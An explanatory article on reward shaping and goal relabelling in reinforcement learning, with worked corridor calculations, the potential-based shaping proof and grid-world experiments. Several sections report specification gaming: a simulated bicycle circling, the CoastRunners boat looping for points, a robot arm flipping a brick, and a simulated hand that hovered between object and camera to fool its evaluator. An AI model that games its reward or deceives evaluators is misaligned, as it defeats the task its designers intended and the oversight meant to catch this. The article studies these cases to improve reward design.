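# Reward shaping and goal relabelling: two ways to teach an agent tasks in which success is rare

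## Rare success signals and the two remedies

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error, without being shown the correct moves. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward, that depends on the result. Over many attempts, it comes to favour the actions that have brought more reward. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe the use of a reward to express a goal as one of the approach's most distinctive features.

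An agent rewarded only for finishing a task learns nothing while every attempt fails, and on a hard task the early attempts usually all fail. Reward shaping adds rewards for progress. Goal relabelling leaves the reward rule unchanged and treats a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at whatever the agent did achieve. Papers on both methods go back to the 1990s, and researchers still apply both to robots and language-model agents.

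### States, rewards and returns

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, defines it with five items, (S, A, p, r, γ). S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, p gives the probability of each next state, r gives the reward, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state and action are all one needs to predict the next state and reward. Sutton and Barto's example is an office robot that collects empty cans. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search, wait for someone to bring it a can, or go back to recharge. It earns 1 for each can and −3 whenever the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it.

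At step t the agent is in state sₜ, takes action aₜ and receives reward Rₜ₊₁. Its aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole attempt, with later rewards counting for less. The return expresses this:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

When the discount factor γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. Discounting also keeps the total reward finite when an attempt never ends. With γ = 0.99, for example, a reward of 1 on every step adds up to 100.

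A policy is a rule for choosing actions:

π(a|s) = the probability of taking action a in state s

A Q-value grades a single choice under such a rule:

Q^π(s, a) = the expected return after taking action a in state s and following π from then on

An optimal policy is one whose Q-values no other policy can beat, in any state and for any action. An agent that knew the optimal Q-values would have an easy life, since it could simply take the action with the largest value in each state. In practice it has to estimate them, and a widely used rule for doing so, Q-learning, adjusts one estimate after each step:

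Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the agent has reached, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α scales the adjustment. The bracketed term is the new estimate of the step's value minus the old one.

The maximum in that rule refers to the best next action according to the current estimates, whether or not the agent takes it. An agent can therefore explore by behaving in one way while it learns about another way of behaving. Sutton and Barto call the policy that produces the data the behaviour policy, b, and the policy being learned about the target policy, π. Learning is off-policy when b ≠ π. A human expert or an ordinary controller can also supply the data. The behaviour policy must sometimes take every action that the target policy would take, so π(a|s) > 0 must imply b(a|s) >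 0. Sutton and Barto call this condition coverage. Off-policy estimates often vary more and settle more slowly than on-policy estimates.

### A corridor with one reward

As an example, an agent starts in a corridor, 10 cells from the goal. On each step it moves one cell, either towards the goal or away from it. It receives a reward of 10 for entering the goal, which ends the attempt, and 0 on every other step. The discount factor is 0.99. There is no time limit, so an attempt may never end. The state is the agent's current cell.

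The reward here is sparse, meaning that it depends only on whether the agent completes the task, not on how close it comes. An agent that turns back one cell short of the goal earns the same reward as one that sets off in the wrong direction.

Discounting matters in such a task because it gives the agent a reason to succeed quickly. Sutton and Barto ask why a maze robot shows no improvement when it earns 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. Every run that ends in escape has a return of 1, whether it took 10 steps or 10,000, so the robot has no incentive to find a shorter route. With γ = 0.99, an earlier escape has a higher return. A reward of −1 for every step before the escape, a common choice for mazes, has a similar effect.

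### Why rare success stalls learning

If all the Q-values in the corridor start at zero, a step that does not reach the goal changes no estimate. The reward, the old estimate and the best estimate at the next cell are all 0, so the bracket in the Q-learning rule is also 0. Both directions therefore keep the same estimated value until the agent first reaches the goal.

Only the estimate for the step into the goal changes, rising from 0 to 5 with α = 0.5. The next time the agent enters the cell beside the goal from the cell before it, the estimate for that earlier step rises to 0.5 × 0.99 × 5, or about 2.5. The value of the goal spreads back along the corridor one cell at a time, but only after a first success.

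In the corridor, the agent soon reaches the goal by luck. But if every attempt ended after ten steps, an agent that chose its direction by tossing a coin would reach the goal once in 1,024 attempts. With thirty cells and thirty steps, it would succeed about once in a billion attempts, and a robot arm has far more than two options at each moment. Replacing the 0 for failure with −1, as Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues do in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), does not help by itself, because failed attempts of the same length still have the same return. Sutton and Barto describe agents that wander aimlessly for long periods, and they note that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called this the "plateau problem" in 1961.

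A late reward alone does not cause the stall. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, began with random network weights and played 4.9 million games against itself, and its only outside signal was who won at the end. Since each game had a winner, the program could compare moves that led to a win with moves that led to a loss from the first game onwards. In the corridor with a short time limit, the reward is sparse and almost no attempt earns it, so the agent has almost no successes to compare with its failures.

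### Changing the reward or changing the goal

Reward shaping changes what earns a reward. The designer adds an extra reward F to the task's own reward R, and the agent learns from the sum R + F. In the corridor F might be a small bonus for each step towards the goal, so that the two directions have different scores from the very first move. The designer has to know what progress looks like, which is trivial in a corridor and much harder for a robot that handles objects. Andrychowicz and colleagues mention a project of 2017 in which engineers taught a robot to stack one brick on another. The reward had five fairly complicated terms, and the engineers had to weight them carefully against each other. The bonus can also draw the agent away from the task. In Sutton and Barto's example, a chess program that earns something for each captured piece might learn to capture pieces even at the cost of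 losing the game. (They use the word "shaping" itself in an older sense, from the psychologist B. F. Skinner's work on animal training, for a reward that starts out easy to earn and that the trainer gradually makes harder.)

Goal relabelling changes the goal against which an attempt is judged. Andrychowicz and colleagues imagine a hockey player who shoots at the net and misses to the right. A standard algorithm treats the shot as a failure and learns little or nothing from it. But the shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the learner can store it as a success at that other goal. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, give the example of someone who passes the dentist while walking to the supermarket and has therefore also made a successful trip to the dentist. To learn from relabelled attempts,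 the agent needs a goal-conditioned policy, π(a|s, g), which takes both the state s and the goal g as inputs, so that practice at one goal can improve its performance at others. In the corridor, an attempt that got three cells along becomes a successful trip to the third cell. The new label is valid because the goal affects only the agent's choices, not the corridor itself. Relabelling does make the data off-policy, as Matthews and colleagues point out, since an agent heading for the dentist would generally have acted differently from one heading for the supermarket.

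### What is optimal and what a learner finds

Either method can be judged by what information it requires, whether it changes which behaviour is best, and what happens when its assumptions fail. Shaping requires a measure of progress. The requirements of relabelling are less obvious. For Hindsight Experience Replay, its most common form, Matthews and colleagues list a binary reward for each goal and a function that maps any state to the one goal it achieves. The learner must also be able to work out what reward an attempt would have earned under the new goal. These requirements are easy to meet when goals are positions in space. They are harder to meet for a goal such as washing the dishes, because many states of a kitchen satisfy it and a single state may satisfy several goals at once.

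Whether a method changes the optimal policy is a separate question from whether the agent ever learns that policy. The states, transition probabilities, rewards and γ determine the optimal policy. What the agent learns also depends on its initial estimates, how it explores and how long it trains.

Shaping can change which policy is optimal. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, describes the risk of adding rewards arbitrarily: the learner converges on a policy that is optimal with the extra rewards but poor at the original task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known "bugs" of this sort to shaping rewards that were not potential-based. A potential-based reward is the difference in a score, or potential, between one state and the next, and adding it leaves the optimal policy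 unchanged. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a case study of a humanoid robot learning to run, notes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler, direct shaping without this guarantee. Relabelling changes the data from which the agent learns but keeps the reward rule, and therefore the optimal policy for each goal.

Even when the optimal policy is unchanged, the agent may not find it. Wiewiora points out that an agent must reach a goal state at least once before it can find an optimal policy, and that the starting Q-values strongly affect how long this takes. If they are below the true optimal values, as the zeros in the corridor are, the time to the first success can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, but it grows only polynomially if they start high and actions have deterministic outcomes.

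Suppose every estimate in the corridor starts at 10. A step that earns no reward then appears to be worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, so its estimate falls a little. Actions the agent hasn't tried now look better than those it has, which leads it into new cells. The reward and the optimal policy stay the same, and only the search changes. Polynomial time in the number of states is fine for a corridor but of little use for a robot arm, whose joint angles and velocities can combine in more ways than any agent could try.

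There is an argument for sometimes accepting a shaping reward that changes the optimal policy. Sutton and Barto report computational experiments in which agents with limited time or information came closer to the designer's goal when their reward specified a different goal. They compare this to taste in animals, which cannot measure the nutritional value of most foods and instead evolved a liking for certain flavours. That liking works well enough in most settings and badly in some. A designer who changes the optimal policy gives up the guarantee that a policy optimal for the shaped reward is also optimal for the real task, and so has to check the resulting behaviour against that task.

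A success rate of zero can mean that the agent has never found the goal, or that it has found a behaviour that earns more reward than reaching the goal. Longer training may help in the first case, but in the second it will only reinforce the wrong behaviour. One way to tell the cases apart is to compare the return from the agent's current behaviour, including any bonuses, with the return from a run that completes the task. If the failing behaviour earns more, the problem is in the reward.

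## A bicycle that rode in circles and a boat that never finished

An early experiment with shaping produced a behaviour that its designers had rewarded unintentionally. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had a program learn to keep a simulated bicycle upright and, at the same time, ride it to a particular place. The target was 1,000 metres from the start, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024).

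### Learning to balance, then to steer

*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes how the agent first learned to balance. At each step it received the bicycle's angle of lean, the first and second derivatives of that angle, and the handlebars' angle and angular velocity. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean to one side. The only feedback was a punishment when the bicycle fell over.

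The learning rule was Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that updates each estimate using the action the agent actually takes next, not the best one. Each choice leaves a trace that fades over the following steps, and λ sets how quickly it fades. When the bicycle falls, the algorithm lowers its estimate of each recent choice in proportion to what is left of that choice's trace, so a turn of the handlebars just before the fall is marked down more than one made long before it.

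A punishment for falling is no more detailed than a reward for reaching the goal, but it does not stall learning. Attempts end in falls at different times, and discounting makes the penalty smaller for a later fall, so the agent can tell better attempts from worse ones. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was 7 metres. The researchers stopped training once an agent could stay upright for 1,000 seconds. Randløv puts the average for 40 agents at about 500 falls, though this figure is rough.

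Reaching the target is harder to learn this way. An agent that has learned only to stay upright has no reason to prefer one direction, and it is unlikely to reach a spot a kilometre away by chance. Steering also interferes with balance. To turn right, the bicycle must first lean right, and pushing the handlebars to the left produces that lean. Cook, in *It takes two neurons to ride a bicycle*, initially suspected that this push to the left was a bug in the simulator.

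Randløv and Alstrøm therefore added a reward for riding towards the goal. In their first experiments they did not punish the agent for riding away from it, and the agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. They noted that their reward function had encouraged this. With the goal far away, the agent collected the reward while approaching it for half of each lap and lost nothing while riding away for the other half. If the reward was proportional to the ground gained, ten laps of a circle of 50-metre radius would have earned as much as riding the whole kilometre to the goal.

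The bicycle rode in circles only in the first experiments. The final system reached the target, using one neural network to balance and another to steer.

### One-sided payments in the corridor

The same fault is easy to calculate in the corridor, where the agent starts 10 cells from a goal worth 10 and the discount factor is 0.99. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step away. An agent that walks straight to the goal collects ten bonuses and the goal reward:

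(1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹) + 10 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 9.6 + 9.1 = 18.7

An agent that steps forward and back for ever collects a bonus on every other step:

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3

Going nowhere earns more than two and a half times as much as finishing. The agent can do slightly better by walking to the last cell before the goal and stepping back and forth there, which earns about 54.1. The bonus has made this the optimal policy, replacing walking straight to the goal.

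The bonus does help at first. A forward step pays immediately and a backward step does not, so the agent soon finds the goal and learns that entering it from the last cell is worth 1 + 10 = 11. Sooner or later it tries stepping back from that cell instead. It earns nothing for the step back, 1 for returning, and then 11 for going in:

0 + 0.99 × 1 + 0.99² × 11 ≈ 11.8

Each extra detour increases the agent's return, so as its estimates become more accurate, it stops entering the goal altogether. The agent therefore completes the task when it is half-trained but not when it is fully trained. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a review of such cases by DeepMind researchers, points out that a very good algorithm may exploit a slight error in the reward that a poorer one would miss, and concludes that getting the reward right can matter more as algorithms improve.

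### Why tuning the payment is fragile

The obvious repair is to make the bonus smaller. Call it b. From the last cell, entering the goal earns b + 10. Stepping back and then going to and fro for ever earns bγ/(1 − γ²), which is about 49.7b when γ = 0.99. Finishing is therefore the better choice only if b is below about 0.205. The limit depends heavily on the discount factor:

| Discount factor γ | Bonus per step must stay below |
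|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.68 |
| 0.99 | 0.205 |
| 0.999 | 0.020 |
| 1 (no discounting) | no positive bonus is safe |

If a designer raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999 for an unrelated reason, such as giving distant rewards more weight, a bonus of 0.1 that had been safe would become five times too large. Raising the reward for the goal has the same weakness. With a bonus of 1, that reward must be almost 49 when γ = 0.99 and almost 499 when γ = 0.999.

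Penalising the agent for each step does not necessarily help either. An example from a 2016 lecture on the paper by Ng and colleagues has no discounting, a penalty of 1 for every step, a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction and a reward of 100 for reaching the goal. The agent therefore gains 2 by stepping forward and loses 1 by stepping back. Doing both returns it to where it started with a net gain of 1, so by repeating the pair often enough it can collect more than any fixed reward for finishing.

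A time limit does not fix the reward either. Suppose every attempt in the corridor ends after 20 steps and the agent can see how many remain. With a bonus of 1, its best plan is to linger beside the goal and enter on the last step, for a return of about 22.1. The agent completes the task but takes twice as long as necessary.

A better repair is to charge for steps in the wrong direction. If a step away costs 1, stepping to and fro for ever earns only

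1 − 0.99 + 0.99² − … = 1/(1 + 0.99) ≈ 0.5

while the direct walk still earns 18.7. This works in the corridor because each step covers the same distance. A bicycle can approach slowly and retreat quickly. Imagine one that travels at 2 metres per second, earns 1 for each second spent approaching the goal and loses 1 for each second spent moving away. Riding at 60 degrees to the direction of a distant goal, it gets only 1 metre closer each second. After 20 seconds of this it can turn and ride directly away for 10 seconds, which cancels all 20 metres of progress and leaves it with a profit of 10. By drifting left on one approach and right on the next, it can repeat the manoeuvre indefinitely.

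The penalty for moving away from the goal has to match the distance lost, not the time taken to lose it. It also has to account for discounting, which makes a penalty count slightly less than a bonus received one step earlier. The potential-based rewards of Ng and colleagues meet both conditions.

### The boat and its score

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that drove a boat in circles in the computer game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim of the game is to finish a boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. Players score points by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for testing learning systems on racing games.

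The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course normally.

The boat's circling looks like the bicycle's, but according to OpenAI, which ran the experiment, the points for hitting targets were the game's own score and were not added to a reward for finishing. Krakovna and colleagues instead describe them as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy from finishing the race to going in circles. OpenAI's account is preferable because the later article cites it as its source.

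If the targets were a shaping reward F added to a correct task reward R, the designer could remove F or replace it with a potential-based version, and finishing the race would again be optimal. If the score is itself R, circling in the lagoon is a very good solution to the problem the agent was given. A potential-based bonus would preserve whatever policy is best for the score, whether or not that policy finishes the race, so the designer has to write a new task reward.

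Without a separate reward for finishing, the problem is also harder to notice. If there had been one, a log of the two rewards would have shown the bonus rising while the agent finished no races. OpenAI's agent had only the score, which was higher than human players' scores, so someone had to watch the boat to see the problem. The behaviour may not count as a failure unless someone wanted the agent to finish the race. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if a benchmark is meant to test how well an algorithm pursues a given objective, an agent that exploits a loophole has done well.

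In 2016 OpenAI suggested three remedies, each of which adds information about the race that the score lacks. An agent could learn from demonstrations, since nearly all human players try to finish. People could rate its attempts, and OpenAI thought that a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. Or the agent could train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a racing game is usually to finish. OpenAI was cautious about this last idea because an agent that had learned from games with a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly treat leaving the road as minor where the stakes were higher.

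### Stacking one brick on another

The bicycle's only bonus was for heading in the right direction. When a task has several stages, designers are tempted to reward each one. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm had six joints and three fingers, and each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds of simulated time.

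With a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise, the agents made no progress on the full task. The team then tried rewards for the earlier stages:

| Stage | Condition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | the point between the fingertips is in a box around the brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | the brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | the bricks are stacked | 1 |

With the grasping reward added, the arm learned to grasp, but slowly. A reward for reaching made this much faster, but the arm still did not learn to stack. It learned the whole task only with the addition of smoothly varying rewards, which rose as the fingers approached the brick and again as the arm carried the brick towards its target position. With these rewards, the agents needed fewer than 10 million steps to learn the task.

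This is good evidence that shaping can make an otherwise hopeless task learnable. Popov and colleagues also report several failures, which are evidence of how much the designer has to get right. In one, the arm learned to grip the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In another, it held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because it would lose the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward.

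The case of the arm that would not let go differs slightly from that of the corridor. The arm collected the reward for grasping on every step that it held the brick. At the rates in the table, and leaving discounting aside, an arm that has hold of the brick with 100 steps to go can collect 100 × 0.25 = 25 by keeping it. If it gives up the reward for 10 steps to stack the brick, and then collects 1 on each of the remaining 90, it gets 90. The optimal policy at those rates is therefore still to stack. To discover this, though, the arm has to accept a temporary loss of reward, and an inexperienced arm that lets go will presumably drop the brick most of the time. The reward may have been different when the team saw the failure, but the calculation shows that a graded reward can trap a learner without changing which policy is best.

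In a third failure, the arm flipped the brick over. Popov and colleagues attribute this to a grasping reward calculated from the wrong reference point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues describe the reward as depending on the height of the brick's bottom face. Turning the brick upside down puts that face on top, so the arm could raise the measured height without lifting the brick. If only that height counts, flipping the brick earns the reward and is much easier than stacking.

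Krakovna and colleagues present the flip as an example of a badly specified final outcome, whereas for Popov and colleagues it came from a reward for an intermediate stage. Both versions call for a similar change to the measurement. Krakovna and colleagues suggest requiring that the top face be above the bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the top of the other brick. They add that such conditions are easy to overlook.

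Popov and colleagues also trained the arm without the graded rewards. They began each attempt at a random point along the path that an already trained controller took to complete the task. Some attempts therefore started with the brick nearly in place, so the arm could succeed by luck. With a reward only for stacked bricks, every agent learned the task within a million steps, a tenth of the number given for the shaped reward. A simpler version, which started some attempts with the brick already in the gripper, was not enough by itself. The method does not change the reward, but it needs a controller or a human demonstrator who can already do at least part of the task.

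### Repeated payments and wrong measures

In the corridor, every step that counts as progress does bring the agent closer to the goal, but the agent can earn the bonus for the same cell repeatedly. With the flipped brick, the measure of progress is wrong, so the arm would get credit for an upside-down brick even if it could earn the reward only once.

A designer can look for bonuses that the agent could collect repeatedly by tracing any route that returns it to its starting state and adding up the discounted bonuses along the way. If the total is positive, the agent gains by going round again, and the designer then needs to check only whether that gain is larger than what the agent gives up by not finishing. To find a wrong measure, the designer has to look for situations that score well but are no closer to completing the task, which is harder because there is no fixed list of situations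 to check. Human evaluators can be fooled by such situations too. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to fool its evaluator by hovering between the object and the camera.

The boat had both of these faults, and fixing one can leave the other in place. If each target had given a reward only once, the boat would have gained nothing by continuing to circle in the lagoon, and it might well have followed the rest of the targets around the course. (The agent's state would then have to record which targets it had already hit, since otherwise the same state and action could earn different rewards.) But even after hitting every target, the boat would still have received no reward for crossing the finishing line.

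## Grid worlds: progress rewards that keep the best policy the same

The formula for potential-based rewards that Ng and colleagues published in 1999 works in any Markov decision process. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually a rough estimate of how close the state is to the goal. The shaping reward for a step from s to s′ is the change in potential, with the new potential discounted:

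F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that the shaped reward, R + F, and the task reward, R, have the same optimal policies. This holds even if the potential is inaccurate. If a designer puts the highest potential in the wrong corner of a map, the agent may learn much more slowly, but the best policy stays the same.

### How the shaping rewards cancel

Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is

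[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The potential of s₁ appears twice, as +γΦ(s₁) when the agent arrives and as −γΦ(s₁) when it leaves, and the two terms cancel. The same happens for every later state except the last. After n steps only the two ends of this "telescoping" sum remain:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero over an attempt that never ends, and the total is −Φ(s₀). This total depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy receives the same total shaping reward.

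In the corridor, the obvious potential is minus the distance left: −10 at the start and 0 at the goal. With γ = 0.99, the step from 10 cells away to 9 earns 0.99 × (−9) + 10 = 1.09. The step back earns 0.99 × (−10) + 9 = −0.90. An agent that steps to and fro for ever collects

1.09 − 0.99 × 0.90 + 0.99² × 1.09 − … = 10

and an agent that walks straight to the goal also collects 10 in shaping rewards. Only the task reward now separates the two.

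| Behaviour | Task reward only | With a bonus of 1 per step nearer | With Φ = −distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 9.1 | 18.7 | 19.1 |
| Step to and fro for ever | 0 | 50.3 | 10.0 |

One trip forward and back still earns a small net shaping reward, 1.09 − 0.89 = 0.20. Wiewiora writes that no cycle of states yields a net benefit from the shaping, which is slightly too strong for the loop by itself. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, says more carefully that a loop may earn shaping reward, but no policy can raise its total by looping. In the corridor, the trip delays the walk to the goal by two steps, which reduces the value of the walk's shaping rewards from 10 to 0.99² × 10 = 9.80, so the agent loses exactly the 0.20 it gained.

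### The proof from the Bellman equation

The telescoping sum compares whole attempts. The proof by Ng and colleagues works on single choices and gives the exact relation between the two sets of Q-values. It starts from the Bellman equation, which defines the optimal Q-value of an action as the expected reward for the next step plus γ times the best Q-value available afterwards:

Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

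E stands for the average over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the next action a′. The first step of the proof is to subtract Φ(s) from both sides:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ] − Φ(s)

The second is to add γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and take it away again. Since Φ(s′) is the same whatever the agent does next, the subtraction can go inside the maximum:

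Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

The middle terms, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), are the shaping reward F. If Q̂(s, a) is short for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), the line becomes

Q̂(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, and its solution is the shaped task's optimal Q-values. Therefore

Q*(shaped)(s, a) = Q*(original)(s, a) − Φ(s)

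Shaping subtracts the same number, Φ, from the value of every action in a state, so the best action stays the same. At the start of the corridor, the original values are 9.14 for a step forward and 8.95 for a step back. With Φ = −10 they become 19.14 and 18.95, and the value of a step forward is still higher by about 0.18.

The relation holds for the Q-values of any policy, not only the optimal one. A policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped task is therefore just as close to optimal for the original task. This matters because most agents stop training before they reach the optimum.

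Without discounting, the proof also requires a final state that the agent cannot leave and that yields no more reward, and every policy must eventually reach it. For the relation above to hold exactly, the final state's potential must be 0.

The relation also suggests that a good potential Φ(s) is the optimal value of the state, the return that an optimal agent can expect from there. All the optimal values of the shaped task are then zero. In the corridor, a step towards the goal would earn exactly 0 and a step away a little less than 0, so the agent could tell from a single reward whether it had moved correctly. Knowing the optimal values would make training unnecessary, but a designer who doesn't know them can try to approximate them.

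### Bonuses of any other form

Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that if F does not have the potential-based form, there are some transition probabilities and some task reward R for which no policy that is optimal for R + F is optimal for R. The only other changes they count as always safe are multiplying the reward by a positive number and adding a constant to it.

A short argument shows why. Let B(s) be the bonus that F gives for going from s to the final state in a single step. If F(s, s′) = B(s) − γB(s′) held for every step, F would be potential-based, with Φ = −B. So for any other F there is at least one step where it fails. Going from s to the end by way of s′ then earns a different total bonus from going there directly. Now build a task in which the agent at s has just these two routes, and give the one with the smaller bonus a task reward of half the difference. It is the better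 route in the task and the worse one after shaping. (If F gives different bonuses to two actions that lead to the same state, a choice between those two actions serves the same purpose.)

A bonus that is not potential-based can still keep the best policy the same in some tasks, as the bonus of 0.1 per step did in the corridor with γ = 0.99. But the designer would have to check that bonus again after changing the task reward or the layout of the corridor. A potential-based bonus would not need another check.

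Bahrpeyma notes that the converse applies only to bonuses that must be safe for all transition dynamics, though people sometimes take it to mean that all useful shaping must be potential-based. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of one given task. Someone who knows more about the task, or who can adjust the bonus during training, therefore has more freedom in choosing a bonus. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) uses this freedom for curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. It corrects the bonus at each step, using the agent's estimates of what its actions are worth in the task, so that actions that are worse for the task stay worse with the bonus. Bahrpeyma reports that the method kept the benefit of curiosity in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game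 with very rare rewards, where earlier potential-based corrections did no better than exploring without a bonus. The method's guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy.

### Two grid worlds

Ng and colleagues tested their potentials on square grids, where the agent starts in one corner and the goal is in the opposite one. Each attempt to move north, south, east or west succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise the agent moves in a random direction. Each step gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, so the best policy is the one that reaches the goal in the fewest steps on average. The random moves mean that even a policy that heads the wrong way will eventually reach the goal, which satisfies the condition that every policy must finish.

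The step cost is the same everywhere and gives no hint about direction. For a potential, Ng and colleagues estimated the number of steps remaining. The Manhattan distance is the number of rows plus the number of columns between the agent and the goal. From most squares an attempt to move towards the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress, since the random moves roughly cancel out. The expected cost of the journey is therefore about

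Φ₀(s) = −(Manhattan distance to the goal) / 0.8

A successful step towards the goal raises this potential by 1.25 and has an original reward of −1, so its shaped reward is 0.25. A step away has a shaped reward of −2.25. An attempt to move towards the goal has an average shaped reward of 0.8 × 1.25 − 1 = 0, as expected when the potential is close to the optimal value. The experiments compared Φ₀ with half of Φ₀ and with no shaping. Half of Φ₀ is a useful test because it increases towards the goal but badly underestimates the distance, as a designer's guess might.

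A second grid had numbered flags, and the agent had to collect flags 1 to 4 in order before going to the goal. Distance to the goal is a poor guide here, since the next flag may lie in the opposite direction. The state therefore has to include the number of flags collected so far, n, and the potential rises with it:

Φ₀(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) × t

Here t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal, and the five targets are the four flags and the goal. The 0.5 presumably represents being halfway to the next target. The potential is −0.9t before the first flag and −0.1t after the fourth, so each flag gives the agent a one-time reward of 0.2t. Ng and colleagues also tried a more finely tuned estimate, Φ₁, on the same grid.

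They concluded that potentials based on distance and on subgoals can lead to "substantial reductions in learning time". The tests used small grids, where the designer could write a good estimate of the remaining distance in one line. The results show how much a well-informed potential can help, but they are weaker evidence about tasks where nobody knows the distance to success.

### A bonus on each step or a better starting estimate

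In 2003 Wiewiora showed that, for an agent that keeps its Q-values in a table, potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing the starting Q-values. He compared two learners. One starts from some table of Q-values and receives the shaping reward. The other receives no shaping reward, but starts from the same table with Φ(s) added to the value of every action in each state s.

Suppose the first learner's Q-values start at zero and the second's start at the potential of each cell. Both learners take the step from 10 cells away to 9 in the corridor. The first receives a shaping reward of 1.09, so its Q-learning error is 1.09 + 0.99 × 0 − 0 = 1.09. The second receives no reward, but its values start at −10 in the first cell and −9 in the next, so its error is 0 + 0.99 × (−9) − (−10) = 1.09. With the same learning rate, both estimates rise by the same amount.

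Wiewiora's proof extends this by induction. As long as the two learners have had the same experiences, their estimates have changed by the same amounts, so their tables still differ only by Φ(s). Their next errors are then equal, because one learner gets γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as a reward and the other's table contributes the same amount. The difference between the tables is the same for all actions in a state, so it does not affect any method of choosing actions that depends only on the gaps between their Q-values. Such methods include always taking the action with the highest Q-value, doing so except for an occasional random move (ε-greedy exploration), and Boltzmann exploration, which favours actions with higher Q-values but never rules out the others.

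In practice, it therefore makes sense to fill in the table with the potentials and leave the reward alone. Wiewiora's results extend to Sarsa, the rule used for the bicycle, and to versions with fading traces. He thought shaping might still be useful with continuous states, where there is no table to fill in. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming the equivalence holds for neural networks, where an update for one state also changes the estimates for others.

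The equivalence also makes the theorem less surprising. Under the usual conditions, Q-learning reaches the optimal values from any starting table, and using a bad potential is equivalent to starting from a bad table. This is also why Wiewiora advises choosing the potential carefully.

### When an attempt has to end

The telescoping sum reduces to −Φ(s₀) only if its final term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), vanishes, and it doesn't when an attempt stops after a fixed number of steps. Attempts can then stop in states with different potentials, and the agent may prefer a policy because of where it stops. Marek Grześ analysed this problem in 2017, and *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains it.

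Suppose every attempt in the corridor ends after five steps. The goal is out of reach, but a coin worth 1 lies in the cell directly behind the agent's starting position. The best policy for the task is to fetch the coin. With Φ = −distance, an agent that ignores the coin and walks five cells forward ends 5 cells from the goal and collects

10 − 0.99⁵ × 5 = 5.2

in shaping rewards. An agent that steps back for the coin and then walks forward ends 7 cells from the goal, and its total is

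1 + 10 − 0.99⁵ × 7 = 4.3

So the shaped reward favours walking towards a goal that the agent can't reach over taking the only reward available.

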